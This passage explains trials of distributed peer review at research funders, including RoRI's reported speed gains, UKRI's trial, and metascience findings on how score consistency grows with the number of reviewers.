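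The main benefit was speed. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) reports in *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver* that distributed review can cut the time to a final decision by more than half. RoRI members designed the trial with the foundation and also analysed it, according to the University of Sheffield's *How to speed up peer review*. In *The Case for Distributed Peer Review in Research*, Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, who worked on the trial, argue that the method also solves the problem of finding reviewers. But the faster decision still took a lot of work, as applicants wrote roughly 1,300 to 1,600 reviews, or about ten per proposal.

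UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, also cut its review time by more than half in a trial, and RoRI reports that UKRI plans to use the method more widely. The UK Metascience Unit, described in its own *A year in metascience (2025)*, runs experiments on UKRI's procedures. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* quotes the unit's finding that score consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. These figures imply a correlation of just under 0.2 between two individual reviewers, about the same as at ALMA. Funders find it very hard to recruit nine outside experts for every proposal, but they can get that many reviews if every applicant has to review other proposals.

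More consistent scores are fairer in one sense, because a proposal's success depends less on who happens to read it, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. The Volkswagen trial could eventually test accuracy more directly, by comparing projects that only the applicants chose with projects that only the panel chose. There will be few of either, so a couple of unusually successful projects could decide the result.
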